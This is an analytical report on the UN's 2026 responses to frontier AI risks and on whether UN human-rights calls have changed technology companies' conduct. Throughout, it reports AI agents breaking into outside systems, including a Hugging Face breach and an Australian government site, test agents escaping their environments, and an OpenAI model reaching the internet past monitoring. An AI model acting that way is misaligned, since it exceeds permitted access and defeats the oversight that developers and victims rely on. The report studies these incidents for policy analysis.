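Anthropic and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had both argued that no company could realistically slow down alone. Bengio told the Council not to accept this. "The race is not a law of nature", he said, but the product of the companies' choices. He added that the companies are able to slow down and had said they would if they could.

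Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position by pausing for two weeks in August. But so short a pause is a weak test of the companies' argument. Any company can choose to leave the race, but none can end it alone, and their argument is about what would happen if a careful developer stopped for a year while a careless one continued.

Bengio seems to accept this, since he added that "we shouldn't count on it" and asked governments to require licences. On this reading, his point is about responsibility, because a company that calls the race unavoidable is asking governments to treat its own decisions as outside its control. The company may still need a law before it will decide differently, and in that case it should support the law. Altman and Amodei did ask governments for common standards, but neither is reported to have asked the Council for a licensing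 system that could refuse them permission.

He also said he understood the suspicion that companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but that many independent experts had validated the reports of agents misbehaving. That is true of the Hugging Face breach, which METR examined and the victim itself documented. The evidence about what will happen next is weaker, and Bengio told ambassadors that the future "remains uncertain and debated".

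### Delangue's warning about fear

Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, was the speaker most worried about exaggeration. He told the Council that describing AI in human terms and illustrating it with science fiction images could frighten the public, and that such stories should not drive decisions. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he had in mind a particular incident in which such coverage had caused needless fear.

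Barrot compared AI with the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and with the beginning of the atomic age. Bengio said the agents had done things that would be crimes if a human had done them.

Language like this can mislead people about what to fix. Someone who pictures a malicious machine may look for ways to make it kinder, when the failures at OpenAI included impossible tasks, a leaky test environment and monitoring that nobody had switched on. However, Delangue's warning does not count against the main proposals. A duty to report incidents makes sense whether or not anybody is afraid, and he wanted a stricter version than the other executives did. His objection applies more to claims about extinction, such as the one in Türk's speech of 7 September, where there is much less to measure and the wording has more influence on how people judge the risk.

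### Where the main governments stood

**The United States** opposed any global regulation of AI. On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", and that the UN should help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also argued that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Kratsios had taken the same position at the Council's 2025 meeting, as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported, so the summer's incidents had not changed it.

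He argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". This is a fair point about the UN, which has few people who could test a frontier model. But it is also an argument for giving governments access to the models, because they will not learn much about them from outside.

**China's** ambassador, Fu Cong, called for countries to keep improving their regulations, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and to give development and security equal weight. These aims are sensible, but the real test would be letting outsiders inspect Chinese developers, and the published accounts do not report him offering that. International limits are also easier to favour when a rival is thought to be ahead.

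**The United Kingdom** came closest to a practical programme. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government", according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He asked for rigorous tests of frontier models, enough transparency for governments to assess what companies are doing, and stronger defences in case the tests miss something. He reminded companies that they had already committed to this transparency and should follow through. Britain hopes to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, and will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China but excludes most UN members.

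France wanted rules written within the UN. Barrot said that AI capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he urged states to set up a global system of governance. France came closest to endorsing a slowdown, but proposed no number or date. Seven weeks later, Macron secured the Paris Call outside the UN, from a group of willing leaders and companies.

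Russia's representative said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide how. The representative also said that any international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia and the United States, which both have a veto, disagree about most things in the Council, but both want decisions about AI to stay at the national level.

### Did the Council agree on anything?

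None of the published accounts of the September meeting mentions a resolution or any other agreed text. This is unsurprising because France had organised a briefing, at which members usually only make speeches. A resolution would have needed nine votes and no veto. Even a non-binding presidential statement needs the consent of all fifteen members. Earlier that month the Council had struggled over a statement on counter-terrorism, partly because of its wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

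Only one proposal moved forward quickly, and it did so outside the Council. Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington on 24 September, their governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation lists the resulting narrow deal on AI incidents among the main developments of the week. The deal resembles the notification system that Amodei described to the Council. It covers the two countries that matter most, but does not directly benefit countries such as Australia, whose government website an American company's agent had entered.

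### What Guterres has asked for

In his speech to the first debate in 2023, *Secretary-General Urges Security Council to Ensure Transparency, Accountability, Oversight*, Guterres warned that the unforeseen consequences of some AI systems could create security risks. He supported the idea of a new UN body for AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. That year he also appointed an advisory group of 39 people, including technology executives and officials from the United States and Russia. No agency with powers to inspect AI developers has followed.

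By September 2026 the Secretary-General was describing runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he called for a framework within a year to manage the risks of AI. The deadline, which Türk's letter lacked, makes this more useful than a general appeal because people will be able to check whether it was met.

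But a "framework" could be anything from a list of principles to a treaty with inspections, so governments could meet the deadline with a weak document. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to do nearly all the work and may have other priorities.

On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that companies must be held to account. This was in effect a request to states, because only they can fine a developer, sue it or order it to stop. The two governments best placed to do this are permanent members of the Council. Guterres had been asking the Council for accountability since 2023, but he could now point to incidents from that summer.

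### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has set up more AI institutions than the Security Council has. In August 2025 it created two bodies by consensus, both limited to non-military uses of AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent governments. They assess existing research, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does, and write a yearly report. The report should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do, so the panel could not have called for licences, as Bengio did. The United States voted against the members' appointment when the General Assembly approved it in February 2026.

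The panel has been quick for a UN body. Days before the September meeting, it published a brief on AI agents that described the Hugging Face breach. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the panel concluded that there was no guarantee that people could reliably keep such agents under control. Diplomats from small countries with no AI institute now have a scientific account that no company or great power wrote. But the panel cannot demand documents from developers, so what it knows about an incident inside OpenAI presumably comes from OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face.

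The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to discuss the panel's findings and compare policies. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027. It produces a summary of the discussion but cannot adopt rules. Its main advantage is that every country can attend, including the many that have no frontier developer and no seat at the G20.

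In the General Assembly's main debate in September, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Interest is growing, but the speakers wanted quite different things.

In November, a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution passed because abstentions do not count, but its 79 supporters are only about 41% of the UN's 193 members. By contrast, the Assembly had created the panel and the Dialogue without a vote just over a year before.

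The 57 votes against the resolution do not show that those governments oppose international rules on AI. Many states have voted against Russian proposals of all kinds since the invasion of Ukraine, and some may have thought this one gave governments too much control or duplicated the Dialogue. The 42 abstentions suggest that many countries did not want to choose between the blocs. The resolution won a majority in the Assembly without broad agreement. A text that lacks the support of most of the countries that could enforce it is unlikely to change what a developer does.

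### Do the red lines exist?

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with strong enforcement. Suggested examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and allowing systems to copy themselves without human control.

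No such international agreement existed by late November 2026. In September, Türk was still asking states to agree on red lines. Amodei had proposed one, a ban on AI-made biological weapons, but states had not adopted it.

Narrower versions of the idea already exist. The EU's AI Act bans certain uses, such as social scoring, but only for the European market. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement, not a treaty. The developers' own capability thresholds are a little like red lines, but a company can change them.

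Some red lines would be much easier to agree on than others. States gain little from letting AI launch their missiles, so they would lose almost nothing by banning it. A limit on AI systems that improve themselves would restrain the work that the leading companies and their governments consider most valuable, and compliance would be hard to check from outside. The next session of the Global Dialogue, the obvious place in the UN to discuss such a limit, is five months after the appeal's deadline.

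## Have UN human-rights calls changed technology companies before?

UN officials and experts were making demands of technology companies long before they turned to frontier AI. The results are hard to judge, because companies change their policies all the time and a change that follows a UN call may have nothing to do with it. Four tests help to tell an effect from a coincidence:

1. The change came after the call. If the company had already promised it, the call deserves little credit.
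2. The company gave the call as a reason.
3. The change matches what the UN asked for and is not a cheaper substitute.
4. Other pressures, such as a regulator's threat or a newspaper investigation, do not explain the change as well.

A company's stated reason is useful evidence but not conclusive. The company may prefer crediting the UN to admitting that it feared a lawsuit, or may refuse to credit a critic who did influence it. The last test is the hardest to pass, because UN experts usually speak about a scandal when journalists, campaigners and governments are already speaking about it. The tests will also miss slow effects, such as a UN recommendation that a parliament turns into law years later.

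### Facebook and the Myanmar army

In 2018, Facebook was the internet for most users in Myanmar. That March, the UN accused the company of playing a "determining role" in the ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority (Stampler, 2018, *Facebook Purged Hundreds Of Accounts Linked To Myanmar’s Military*). Facebook commissioned an independent assessment of its effect on human rights in Myanmar that year, and UN investigators later acknowledged some improvement. But the army's commander-in-chief was still on the platform five months after the accusation.

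On 27 August the Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar, a team of investigators authorised by the Human Rights Council, reported that the army commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and five other generals should face trial. It also called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and the company's response "slow and ineffective", according to DW's *Facebook bans Myanmar army chief over Rohingya*.

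Facebook banned Min Aung Hlaing within hours. *Facebook bans Myanmar army chief, others in unprecedented move* (Slodkowski, 2018) reported that Facebook had never before banned a country's military or political leaders, and that those banned could not appeal.

The company removed 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and one Instagram account, which almost 12 million people followed. Facebook (2018) gave two reasons for the removals. It banned 20 people and organisations because international experts, "most recently" the UN mission, had found evidence that many of them had committed or enabled serious abuses. That ban accounted for only six pages, six accounts and the Instagram account. Facebook removed the other 46 pages and 12 accounts, over 80% of the total, because its own investigation had found that they posed as independent sources of news and opinion while secretly spreading the army's messages.

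The ban on the 20 therefore passes the tests of timing and stated reason, but the larger group of removals fails the test of stated reason. Facebook had probably prepared the ban beforehand, since it can hardly have read the report, chosen the names and traced their accounts in a few hours. If so, the report may have affected when Facebook imposed the ban more than whether it did. That would still be an effect, though a smaller one than the timing suggests.

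Facebook's response only partly matched what the UN wanted. Banning people whom investigators had just accused of grave crimes was a sensible answer to the charge that it had acted too slowly. Facebook also preserved the data it removed, which could help a prosecution, and the mission had used Facebook posts as evidence. But Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018) argued that removing accounts was not enough while Facebook's algorithms promoted hateful posts, because posts that provoke fear and anger tend to spread further. Facebook's announcement mentioned better detection of hate speech, improved reporting tools and more people to review content, but not changes to how the platform ranks posts, which would have affected every user and probably the company's income.

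In October, Facebook took down another 13 pages and 10 accounts, with about 1.35 million followers. Fleishman (2018) described this as a response to a New York Times investigation, and Facebook thanked the newspaper. In December it removed 425 pages, 17 groups, 135 accounts and 15 Instagram accounts, a much larger removal than the one in August. Facebook attributed it to its continuing investigations, which had linked these pages to the army and to pages removed in August. So journalists and Facebook's own staff deserve most of the credit for the later removals.

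Facebook conceded in August that it had been "too slow to act". By then Myanmar's army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country.

### NSO Group's human rights policy

On 25 June 2019 David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology until countries had rules that protected human rights. *UN expert calls for immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use* (United Nations, 2019) quotes him as saying that these tools were "not subject to any effective global or national control". He cited reports that Pegasus had targeted people in 45 countries. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which governments use to break into phones and read what is on them.

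NSO published a human rights policy that September, less than three months later, but the company's owners had promised something similar before Kaye spoke. In February, worried campaigners had written to Novalpina Capital, an investment firm buying a stake in NSO. By 1 March, Novalpina had affirmed the UN Guiding Principles and committed to making NSO follow them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Novalpina Capital Should Respect and Deliver on Its Commitment* (2019). The campaigners' letters and the sale of the company therefore explain the policy at least as well as Kaye's call does. The UN may still deserve some indirect credit, because Novalpina used a UN standard to describe its commitment.

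The policy also fails the test of content, because Kaye wanted sales to stop and NSO kept selling. According to NDTV, NSO replied to him that its technology was a vital tool for saving lives and stopping terrorists and criminals. If NSO believed this, it was never likely to suspend sales voluntarily.

NSO's policy promised internal audits to check whether staff were following it. In May 2021, well over a year later, Amnesty International (2021) wrote that it was still unclear whether these audits had begun, how often they would take place, and whether an independent party with full access to information would carry them out.

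Two months later the Pegasus Project, a collaboration of more than 80 journalists, published stories based on a leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers. Article 19's *Joint open letter by civil society organizations and independent experts* (2021) describes them as the numbers of potential surveillance targets. A number's presence on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone, and some of the numbers may predate the policy. But UN experts soon asked NSO to disclose whether it had "ever conducted any meaningful human rights due diligence", according to CyberScoop. NSO denied knowingly selling its technology for use against victims of human rights abuses. If NSO was following the human rights policy it had adopted nearly two years earlier, it should have been able to answer the experts' question easily.

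The measure most likely to hurt NSO was the US Commerce Department's decision to put the company on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell to it. Four years after his original call, Kaye (2023) mentioned the listing when he supported a proposed American Bar Association resolution on a spyware moratorium. He still described Pegasus as software that clients had repeatedly used to violate human rights around the world.

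### The 2021 call for a moratorium on AI

Michelle Bachelet, Türk's predecessor, made a much broader request on 15 September 2021. She called on states to suspend the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards existed, and to ban any AI application that could not comply with human rights law. According to UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021), she wanted stricter legal requirements where the risk was greater. Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* quotes her concern about systems that decide who gets public services or a chance at a job.

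A government could not easily tell from her call which products to suspend. JD Supra's *UN calls for moratorium on AI systems* notes that the report behind the call was more specific about remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as cameras that identify passers-by from their faces. Any effect of the call should be easiest to find in that technology.

The best-known restrictions on facial recognition do not seem to come from Bachelet's September 2021 call, since they came before it. Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. The European Commission proposed limits on police use of live facial recognition in April 2021.

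In November 2021, seven weeks after Bachelet's call, Facebook announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in users' photos. But it gave public concern and unclear regulation as its reasons. It had also recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle an American lawsuit over the same system, which is a better explanation than Bachelet's call. Her office had not singled out tools for tagging friends in photos.

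The call may still have strengthened campaigners who were already pressing for limits in the EU, where lawmakers later banned some uses of AI. But the EU had begun work on the law before she spoke, and nobody can say how much weaker it would have been without her call.

### Grok's image editing

At the end of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images without the subjects' consent between 29 December and 9 January, including about 23,000 that probably showed children. These figures come from an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, so they are best treated as approximate.

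Dawn's *Grok AI being used to ‘digitally remove women’s clothing’* (2026) reported that by 3 January Grok's own account had posted that there were "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot may have generated this apparent admission by the company, so it is weak evidence of what xAI's managers knew. X promised on 3 January to act against illegal content.

The events that followed suggest that X was responding to governments. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said on 5 January that it had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI to ask how they were complying with their legal duties. The next day the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said X must deal with the problem urgently (both reported in Fortune, 2026). On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) criticised the company for not disabling it. The restriction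 would have reduced the number of images, but paying subscribers could still use the feature to abuse people.

Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok entirely. India ordered X to remove unlawful content, review how it governed Grok and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from undressing images of real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing in places where this is illegal.

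That last condition shows that X was following national laws. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should do more than obey local law, so a woman's protection should not depend on which country the user is in. It is unclear whether any UN body spoke about Grok before these restrictions. Even if one did, X's announcement fits the regulators' demands better than the UN's.

OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records that Grok was still producing such images in early February, despite the restrictions. Even governments that could block the product got only a partial result, although it came within about two weeks.

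### How often companies answer UN experts

The UN publishes figures on replies to letters from the Human Rights Council's independent experts. No study seems to have examined whether companies change their conduct after receiving a letter, so the reply rate is the best systematic evidence available, although it shows only whether a company was willing to engage.

The table uses the UN Human Rights Council's statistics for 2023, its *Communications sent by the special procedures of the Human Rights Council* (2024) and a later report in the Council's series. The percentages are calculated from the UN's counts.

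| Letters sent | Number | Answered | Rate | Technology companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 163 | 58 | 36% | Amazon and NSO answered; Google, TikTok and Telegram did not |
| March to May 2024 | 76 | 22 | 29% | Google answered; Meta, Telegram and X did not |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 24 | 6 | 25% | No major technology company on the list |

The first two rows include international organisations, and the 2023 row also includes armed groups, so neither shows a response rate for companies alone. The last row covers businesses and a few similar bodies. The apparent decline may not be real, because companies in the two later periods had less time to reply before the UN stopped counting. A cautious reading is that roughly a third of recipients answer. The response rate for all the experts' 2023 letters, including those to states, was 43%.

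The lists also show that the reply rate varies widely by subject. In spring 2024 all five Canadian mining companies on the list replied. Ten manufacturers, including Boeing and Lockheed Martin, were sent consecutively numbered letters, and only ThyssenKrupp replied. A mining company that needs local permission to dig may have more reason to answer than an arms maker whose main customer is its own government. The letters to Google, Meta, Telegram and X were also numbered consecutively, which suggests that the experts raised the same subject with all four. Only Google had replied by the end of July.

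Companies seem to have answered campaigners more often than they answered the UN. In *Company responses to human rights reports* (2015), Kamminga, a professor of international law, found that companies answered about 70% of 1,877 requests made between 2005 and 2014 by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to respond to reports of abuse. The gap may have narrowed since, because the Centre's *Company response mechanism* gives an average response rate of 43%.

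A company's reply to UN experts may say little about whether its conduct has changed. Kamminga warned that companies could raise their response rates by having their public relations departments send standard letters. NSO answered the UN experts in 2023, but its answer is not evidence that it had become more careful about its customers.

### Which calls had an effect?

| Case | Did the change follow a UN call? | Did the company cite the call? | Did the change match the request? | Is there a better explanation? |
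|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Yes, within hours | Yes, for the ban on 20 people and organisations | Partly | Not for that ban; Facebook's own investigation explains the other removals |
| NSO, 2019 | The policy did, but its investor's promise came first | Apparently not | No, sales continued | Yes, pressure from campaigners during the sale of a stake |
| AI moratorium, 2021 | Facebook's shutdown of face recognition did | No | Barely | Yes, a costly lawsuit |
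| Grok, 2026 | Unclear whether the UN had spoken | Apparently not | No known request | Yes, regulators and national bans |

Only Facebook's ban passes most of the tests. The UN mission had named particular generals and published detailed evidence against them. Facebook could act by deleting 13 pages and accounts, at almost no cost and without redesigning its product.

Naming a company and documenting the harm are evidently not enough to make it change. Kaye named NSO's product and cited evidence of its use in 45 countries, but he was asking the company to stop, at least temporarily, the sales it depended on. The cost of complying seems to explain the difference between these two cases better than the quality of the evidence does. It also explains why Facebook removed the generals but said nothing about its ranking algorithms.

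Bachelet did not name a company, and the remedy she called for was not easy. She and Kaye both addressed their calls for a moratorium to states, which can make every competitor stop at once, so it would be wrong to treat the companies' inaction as defiance. States mostly did not act on the calls either.

The experts' work with governments offers some support for making specific requests. The Working Group on Arbitrary Detention gives opinions on whether a state is holding a named person unlawfully. In 2024 it learned that at least 50 people covered by its opinions had been released, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025). Some of them would have gone free anyway, but a government can comply with such an opinion by releasing one person, and everybody can see whether it has done so.

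Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Facebook's is famous partly because it is unusual. The Grok case also shows that a company can quickly adopt a cheap, specific remedy without visible help from the UN if it faces regulators who can fine it or governments that can block its product. Facebook faced little such pressure in Myanmar, where the army was unlikely to demand its own removal from the platform. A UN report may therefore matter most where national authorities are responsible for the abuse or do not want to stop it.

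## Did developers act on the UN's calls of 2026?

No published evidence shows that a developer changed its conduct in 2026 because a UN official asked it to. The companies did several things that Türk requested in his open letter of 14 September, but they had begun or promised most of them before he wrote, and they gave other reasons for the rest. Nothing suggests that any company complied with the most burdensome demand, an immediate limit on using AI to build better AI.

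The UN may still have had smaller effects. Executives made promises to the Security Council that they had not put in their written policies, and campaigners began citing Türk's letter.

### Did anyone answer the letter?

A company's reply that credited Türk would be the simplest evidence of an effect. UN News and Arab News mention no reply, but both published their reports on the day he sent the letter. Coverage of his speech in Geneva on 19 November, more than nine weeks later, is more informative. He said he had written to the frontier companies, and complained that there were still "no common rules to pace or steer AI development". The Straits Times' *AI being run in a 'mediaeval' way* mentions no reply. Türk would have had some reason to mention a helpful one, though he might have chosen not to disclose private talks.

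News coverage of the letter reports no meeting about it between his office and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The reasons companies reportedly gave for their new safety measures do not include the letter, the UN Guiding Principles or the Security Council.

A company could still have replied privately or on its own website without the press noticing, and journalists rarely report a polite acknowledgement. The form of the letter also makes it hard to find out whether anyone replied. If it had been a formal letter from one of the Human Rights Council's independent experts, it would have been due to become public by mid-November, along with any reply.

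The Security Council made no collective request to developers. It is too early to judge how developers have responded to Guterres's call in November for a framework within a year.

### The order of events

Dates alone rule out some possible effects.

- **5 June:** Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that Anthropic wants AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors.
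- **28 July:** Employees of AI companies ask Washington to support tools for slowing automated AI research.
- **August:** OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing after their agents' break-ins.
- **7 September:** Türk says he will urge companies "in the coming days" to reduce the risks, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).
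- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes his essay, and Altman promises to admit evaluators too.
- **14 September:** Türk sends his letter, which welcomes Amodei's proposal.
- **20 September:** An OpenAI research model gets onto the internet, and OpenAI begins its 11-day pause.
- **28 September:** The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

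The August pauses came before Türk's speech and letter, so neither can have caused them. His much older and more general appeals for guardrails could in theory have contributed, but he proposed nothing in them like a halt to reinforcement learning.

Türk's influence on Amodei's essay is harder to rule out, since the essay appeared five days after Türk announced that he would write to companies. But Anthropic had wanted to prepare for a slowdown since June, and Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July. In the essay, he gave the Hugging Face breach and the growing use of AI in AI research as his reasons. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, four days before publication, seems more likely to have added urgency than Türk's speech in Geneva. As far as the published record shows, Amodei influenced Türk rather than the other way round.

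The September pause began six days after the UN's letter, so it could have been a response, but OpenAI said it was repairing the weaknesses that had let a model out. It would probably have stopped training for that reason even without the letter. OpenAI likewise cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in the company's own tests.

### What happened to each demand?

The table sets out the demands that Türk's letter made of companies.

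| Demand | Before the letter | After the letter | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen controls, including automated monitoring | OpenAI extended its monitoring, and Anthropic built software to detect and block escapes | OpenAI looked for escape routes, repaired them and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems | A model had reached the internet | Change with another stated cause |
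| Share effective safeguards and lessons from incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' break-ins | OpenAI described how its test agents had escaped | Part of its explanation for resuming training | No change found, since it already published such accounts |
| Carry out human rights due diligence | Tests for severe risks, with little on human rights | No new human rights assessment reported | None | No change found |
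| Agree on safety standards for the whole sector | Joint pledges, but different thresholds | Six companies signed the White House accord, and several agreed in Paris to help create a common framework for evaluating risks | Initiatives by Trump and Macron | Change with another stated cause, though mostly promises |
| Have independent monitoring inside each company | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators | Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, and OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations | Amodei's plan and, for OpenAI, the White House accord | Change with another stated cause |
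| Limit recursive self-improvement immediately | Anthropic and many employees wanted ways to slow automated research if necessary | No limit reported | None | No change found |

No row has enough evidence for a verdict of "change linked to the UN".

The call for independent monitoring looks most like a success. Two companies began to arrange roughly what Türk had requested, though both had promised it two days before his letter. His letter might still have made the promise harder to abandon. If so, it did not help much at OpenAI, whose agreements fell well short of the access Altman had promised.

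The evaluators' topics also count against a UN influence. They are examining covert resistance to developers, misbehaviour in training, alignment tests and biological weapons. If Türk's letter had shaped their work, at least one of them would presumably be asking who an agent might harm and whether anyone had consulted those people. The published descriptions mention neither question.

The lack of change on due diligence is surprising because a company could start cheaply, for example by assigning a few staff to interview people at a hospital that uses its agents. That would cost far less than an 11-day pause. The earlier cases suggest that companies comply when a remedy is both cheap and specific, but Türk did not say which product a company should assess first, or by when.

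He also addressed frontier companies as a group, and a company that receives the same letter as all its competitors can more easily wait for one of them to act first. By contrast, when UN investigators named Myanmar's generals in 2018, Facebook knew whose accounts to remove.

### Has anyone limited recursive self-improvement?

The limit on recursive self-improvement is the best test of the UN's influence, because developers had announced no plan to restrict their own use of AI in research. They were already improving their monitoring and planning to admit evaluators, so progress on those demands is weak evidence of Türk's influence. A company that limited its use of AI in research soon after his letter would have been going beyond its earlier promises.

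No developer appears to have acted on the calls, and evidence suggests that automated research at Anthropic is expanding. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published on 18 November, collects much of this evidence. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic said it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. In its filing for a stock market listing, which the press covered in late October, it disclosed that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. Anthropic also warned in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The institute also cites a METR report of evidence that AI development at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed.

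The institute campaigns against this kind of research and wants Anthropic to stop it, so it chose the most alarming material. The filing is still better evidence than a blog post, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. But it is imperfect evidence, since lawyers tend to fill such documents with warnings about anything that could go wrong.

Writing code is only part of research, and an engineer may still decide what to build, choose the experiments and reject most of the results. If the figure of nearly two is right, Anthropic now does in a little over six months what would otherwise have taken a year. That is a very large change, but it does not mean that Claude can build its successor without people. The figures do not include a measurement from mid-September, so they cannot show how much automated research has grown since Türk's letter. They do make it very unlikely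 that Anthropic cut back sharply in response.

Much less is public about the other developers. OpenAI came closest to what Türk wanted when it stopped training and tool use with its most capable models for 11 days in September. Those models presumably could not do much AI research in that time. But OpenAI stopped to fix its security and resumed once it had done so, whereas Türk wanted the limit to last until researchers had made self-improvement safe.

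Anthropic's position is odd because its chief executive, Amodei, seems to share Türk's concern. He wrote in his essay that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses the company of having "two faces" because it warns the public about the practice while describing it to investors as a competitive advantage. Both descriptions could be sincere, since a company may believe that a technology is dangerous and also that it will lose to its competitors without it. Anthropic has explained most of its decisions since February this way, but it has not met Türk's demand.

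Anthropic's warning to investors could eventually matter more than the letter. If its models dramatically speed up AI research, the company may have to decide whether that triggers its remaining promises to delay.

Developers can also argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) reports that some executives say it is three to five years away. If they mean systems that need little or no human help, a company could say it has nothing to limit yet. Türk's demand makes more sense if it covers the earlier stage, when people are still involved, because rules that began only when people were no longer needed would come rather late.

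Mark Brakel (2026), who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, describes the demand slightly differently in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, writing that Türk had urged countries to pressure companies to adopt the limit. If that is what Türk meant, governments share the blame for the lack of progress. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is reported to have asked a company to adopt such a limit.

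### Promises, proposals and new forums

Amodei's promise to the Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" is the clearest case of a UN meeting leading a developer to make a new commitment. The promise was broader than the company's written policy, and he made it because France had invited him to speak. At the same meeting, Altman called for strong evidence that a system is safe before a company builds it.

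Promises like these are useful if people later hold the speakers to them. When the Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic in November, it compared Amodei's public warnings with the company's filing. But it quoted a warning from his essay and did not mention his promise to the Council in its statement. A promise made to ambassadors may put no pressure on a company unless a campaigner, journalist or investor keeps repeating it.

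States took up several related ideas within a week of the letter. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for evaluations by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

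Türk had asked for some of the same things, but he probably did not inspire the statement, because twenty-two governments would have struggled to draft and approve a text in a week. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers near the beginning to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* notes that the request about evaluators followed Amodei's suggestion. A company's proposal therefore seems to have shaped this request from governments.

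The leaders went further than Amodei in asking UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crossed an agreed threshold. Guterres welcomed the idea the same day. Four of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Britain and France) were not among the signatories. The statement also did not recommend a slowdown, as The Straits Times noted in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

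Brakel praised Amodei and Altman's proposal for on-site inspectors and the leaders' idea of an institution as "excellent first steps". He then cited Türk's letter in support of a limit on recursive self-improvement. That citation is a modest but documented effect of the letter. A campaigner can now present the limit to a government as a request from the UN's human rights chief, which sounds less radical than one from a pressure group.

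The UN had little to do with the most important new forum, the talks on AI safety between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries agreed on 20 September to hold further talks, before their presidents met. In the days around the letter from Geneva, China's minister of state security warned that advanced American models could seriously endanger his country's critical information infrastructure, according to the Greek news site Dnews. That concern gave China a strong reason to want talks, regardless of the letter.

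### What else explains the companies' behaviour?

Incidents explain the pauses best, because both companies gave them as the reason and spent the time on repairs. The incidents also explain much of the wider debate, including the UN's part in it. Türk's office and the leaders who signed the September statement were reacting to the same break-ins as the companies, so a shared cause could easily be mistaken for UN influence.

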